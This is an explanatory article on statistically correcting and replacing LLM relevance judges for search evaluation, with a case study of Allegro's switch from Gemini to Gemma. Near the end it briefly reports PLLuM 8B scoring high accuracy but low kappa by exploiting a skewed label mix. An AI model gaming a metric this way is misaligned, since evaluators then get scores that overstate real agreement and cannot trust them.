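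A poor judge makes the interval wider but doesn't make it invalid. If the error here had a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would be plus or minus 9, and the developer would have had a slightly narrower interval without the judge. A replacement judge therefore can't bias a corrected score, as long as somebody recalculates the correction with the new judge's labels. When comparing two systems, the correction should apply to the difference between them on each query, since the judge may overrate one system more than the other.

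Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the method on BM25 keyword search, using Google's open-weight FLAN-UL2 as the judge. FLAN-UL2 was very lenient, and on the Deep Learning data its labels raised BM25's DCG@10 from 8.25 to 12.93. The corrected intervals contained the true score 95% of the time with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries on that data and fewer than 40 on Robust 2004. Intervals from human labels alone needed at least 40 queries to reach 95% on the Deep Learning data, and on Robust they were still below it in many runs with 100. The corrected intervals were wider than the human-only ones on the Deep Learning data and about the same width on Robust. A second method, conformal risk control, gave the narrowest intervals. It puts an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate around each label and uses the human labels to set the gap between them, but it needs the model's probability for every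 grade.

A fixed discount for leniency wouldn't do the same job, because the bias varies by collection. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), a model's labels raised nDCG@10 by an average of 51% on a set of financial questions and 17% on Natural Questions, and left it unchanged on TREC-COVID. Some of the 51% may be due to missing human labels rather than leniency, since few passages in the financial set have them.

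In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used the correction at Amazon to choose between three versions of a shopping search in India, where the results are products instead of passages. They had human labels for 100 queries and model labels for 8,400. The corrected scores put the three versions in the same order as a later test on live customers, in which the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) adds that the model's labels alone weren't enough to distinguish the versions, because they inflated all three scores.

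It is less clear how much precision the model's labels add. On a public shopping dataset with 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50. Elsewhere, *PRECISE* reports a standard error of 4.45 with 60,000 queries, which is no gain, and 300 queries did better than 60,000. With so few human labels, these differences may be mostly noise.

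### Cost, privacy and fixed weights

Labelling the top four products for those 60,000 queries cost $946 with Claude 3 Sonnet and $79 with Claude 3 Haiku, or about 0.4 and 0.03 cents per label. An open-weight judge on a machine that costs $3 an hour and labels 16 items a second, the speed that the marketplace Allegro reports for product search, would be cheaper than Sonnet if the machine were busy more than about 1% of the time, and cheaper than Haiku if it were busy more than about 16% of the time. The real break-even points are higher, because passages are longer than product names and take more time to label, and somebody has to maintain the machine.

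An open-weight judge keeps passages private only if the developer runs it in-house. Divekar and Majumder removed personal details from queries before a model saw them, which helps protect shoppers' searches but not confidential documents. An organisation that has never been able to send its passages to a proprietary judge has no judgments from one to compare with, so it should test the open-weight judge directly against human judgments.

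Keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee the same labels. Even at temperature 0, hosted models can answer the same request differently, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explain. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two grades are almost equally probable, that difference can change the label from a 1 to a 2.

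A research group that runs the model on its own machines can remove most of this variation. SGLang, a program for running open-weight models, has a mode that makes results independent of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in this mode. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also vary with the type and number of graphics cards, the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic. The effect on kappa is probably small, since NIST's repeat runs were nearly identical.

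Quantisation, a bigger change, stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that a large model fits on a cheaper GPU. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that 2-bit versions gave sharply different answers from the original model, though it tested general benchmarks rather than relevance judging. With milder quantisation, average scores can hide such changes. A quantised model is in effect a different judge, so the test should use the version that will do the labelling.

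### When the provider retires the judge

Developers sometimes have to replace a judge because its provider retires the model. UMBRELA originally used GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, and Microsoft scheduled every version of GPT-4o there to retire on 1 October 2026. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that on its own service it would shut down two GPT-4o versions and GPT-4.1, one of TREC's judges in 2025, on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises on the same page to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Microsoft lists GPT-5.1 as the successor, while OpenAI lists a small GPT-6 model called Luna.

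Hosting services remove open-weight models too. Microsoft scheduled Llama-3.1-405B for removal in June 2026 and a DeepSeek V3 version for July. But a research group can load the same weights elsewhere.

Most developers seem to replace retired models late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code changes that replaced retired models in all kinds of applications and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. That estimate may be too high, because Kim's search terms included a common error message, which favours applications that broke. Fewer than 5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 8% of the replacements that two reviewers confirmed, the application had failed without a visible error; for example, a program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

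A relevance pipeline can fail the same way. If its parser scores unreadable replies as 0, error messages from a retired model will make every new passage look irrelevant. Nobody can run the old judge on new passages after the shutdown, so the comparison in steps 4 to 6 has to happen before then. The developer can reuse the human labels for the next replacement.

### Allegro's replacement

Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, described such a change in detail in *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (August 2026). Its judges grade how well a product's name fits a search, from an exact match to irrelevant, a task similar to passage labelling. About 30 experts had produced more than 380,000 labels in four languages. Two people labelled each product independently, and an expert settled disagreements.

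Allegro's proprietary judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the best open-weight candidate was a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 26B. The table gives each judge's quadratic-weighted kappa with the human labels.

| Language | Gemma 4 26B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.69 | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| Czech | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
| Slovak | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Hungarian | 0.67 | 0.73 | −0.06 |

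Allegro says that its Gemma judge matched Gemini's quality and cut running costs by roughly 60%. The quality claim holds only for Polish, and Allegro still recommends Gemini for the other three languages. Gemma's estimates for those languages would all fall short of Gemini's by more than a margin of 0.05, though without confidence intervals it is impossible to say how certain that is. Gemma's lead in Polish may come from the prompt, because Gemini normally graded a whole page of products per request while Gemma graded one product at a time. In a separate comparison where Gemini also graded one at a time, both scored 0.69.

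The request format strongly affected the open-weight models' results. When Allegro put ten products or a whole page in one prompt, most replies were unreadable. With ten products, a smaller Gemma model's kappa fell from 0.56 to between 0.34 and 0.37. Qwen 3.6 27B had the highest kappa on the Polish data, 0.70, but Allegro rejected it because about 5% of its replies were unreadable. Switching on Gemma's reasoning lowered its kappa from 0.69 to 0.65.

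PLLuM 8B gave the right label to 84% of the Polish products, only three percentage points less than Gemma, but its kappa was 0.17. Allegro attributes this to the model exploiting the uneven mix of labels. In one of Allegro's samples, 82% of products were exact matches.

### What to report

Balog and colleagues ask researchers to publish the model version, the exact prompt and the settings. Anyone who wants to repeat or compare a replacement test needs somewhat more:

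- Model version: the dated release, not just a family name such as Qwen3, and for an open-weight model also the quantisation, the software and whose machines ran it.
- Prompt: the full text, the number of passages per request, the parser's rules and the number of unreadable replies.
- Reasoning effort, along with the temperature.
- Type of kappa: four-grade, binary with its cutoff, or weighted with its weights.
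- Sample: the number of queries and passages, how the developer chose and weighted them, who labelled them, how well those people agreed, and the interval from resampling queries.
- Label frequencies: how often the people and each judge used each grade.
- Margin: its size, and the date on which the developer set it.
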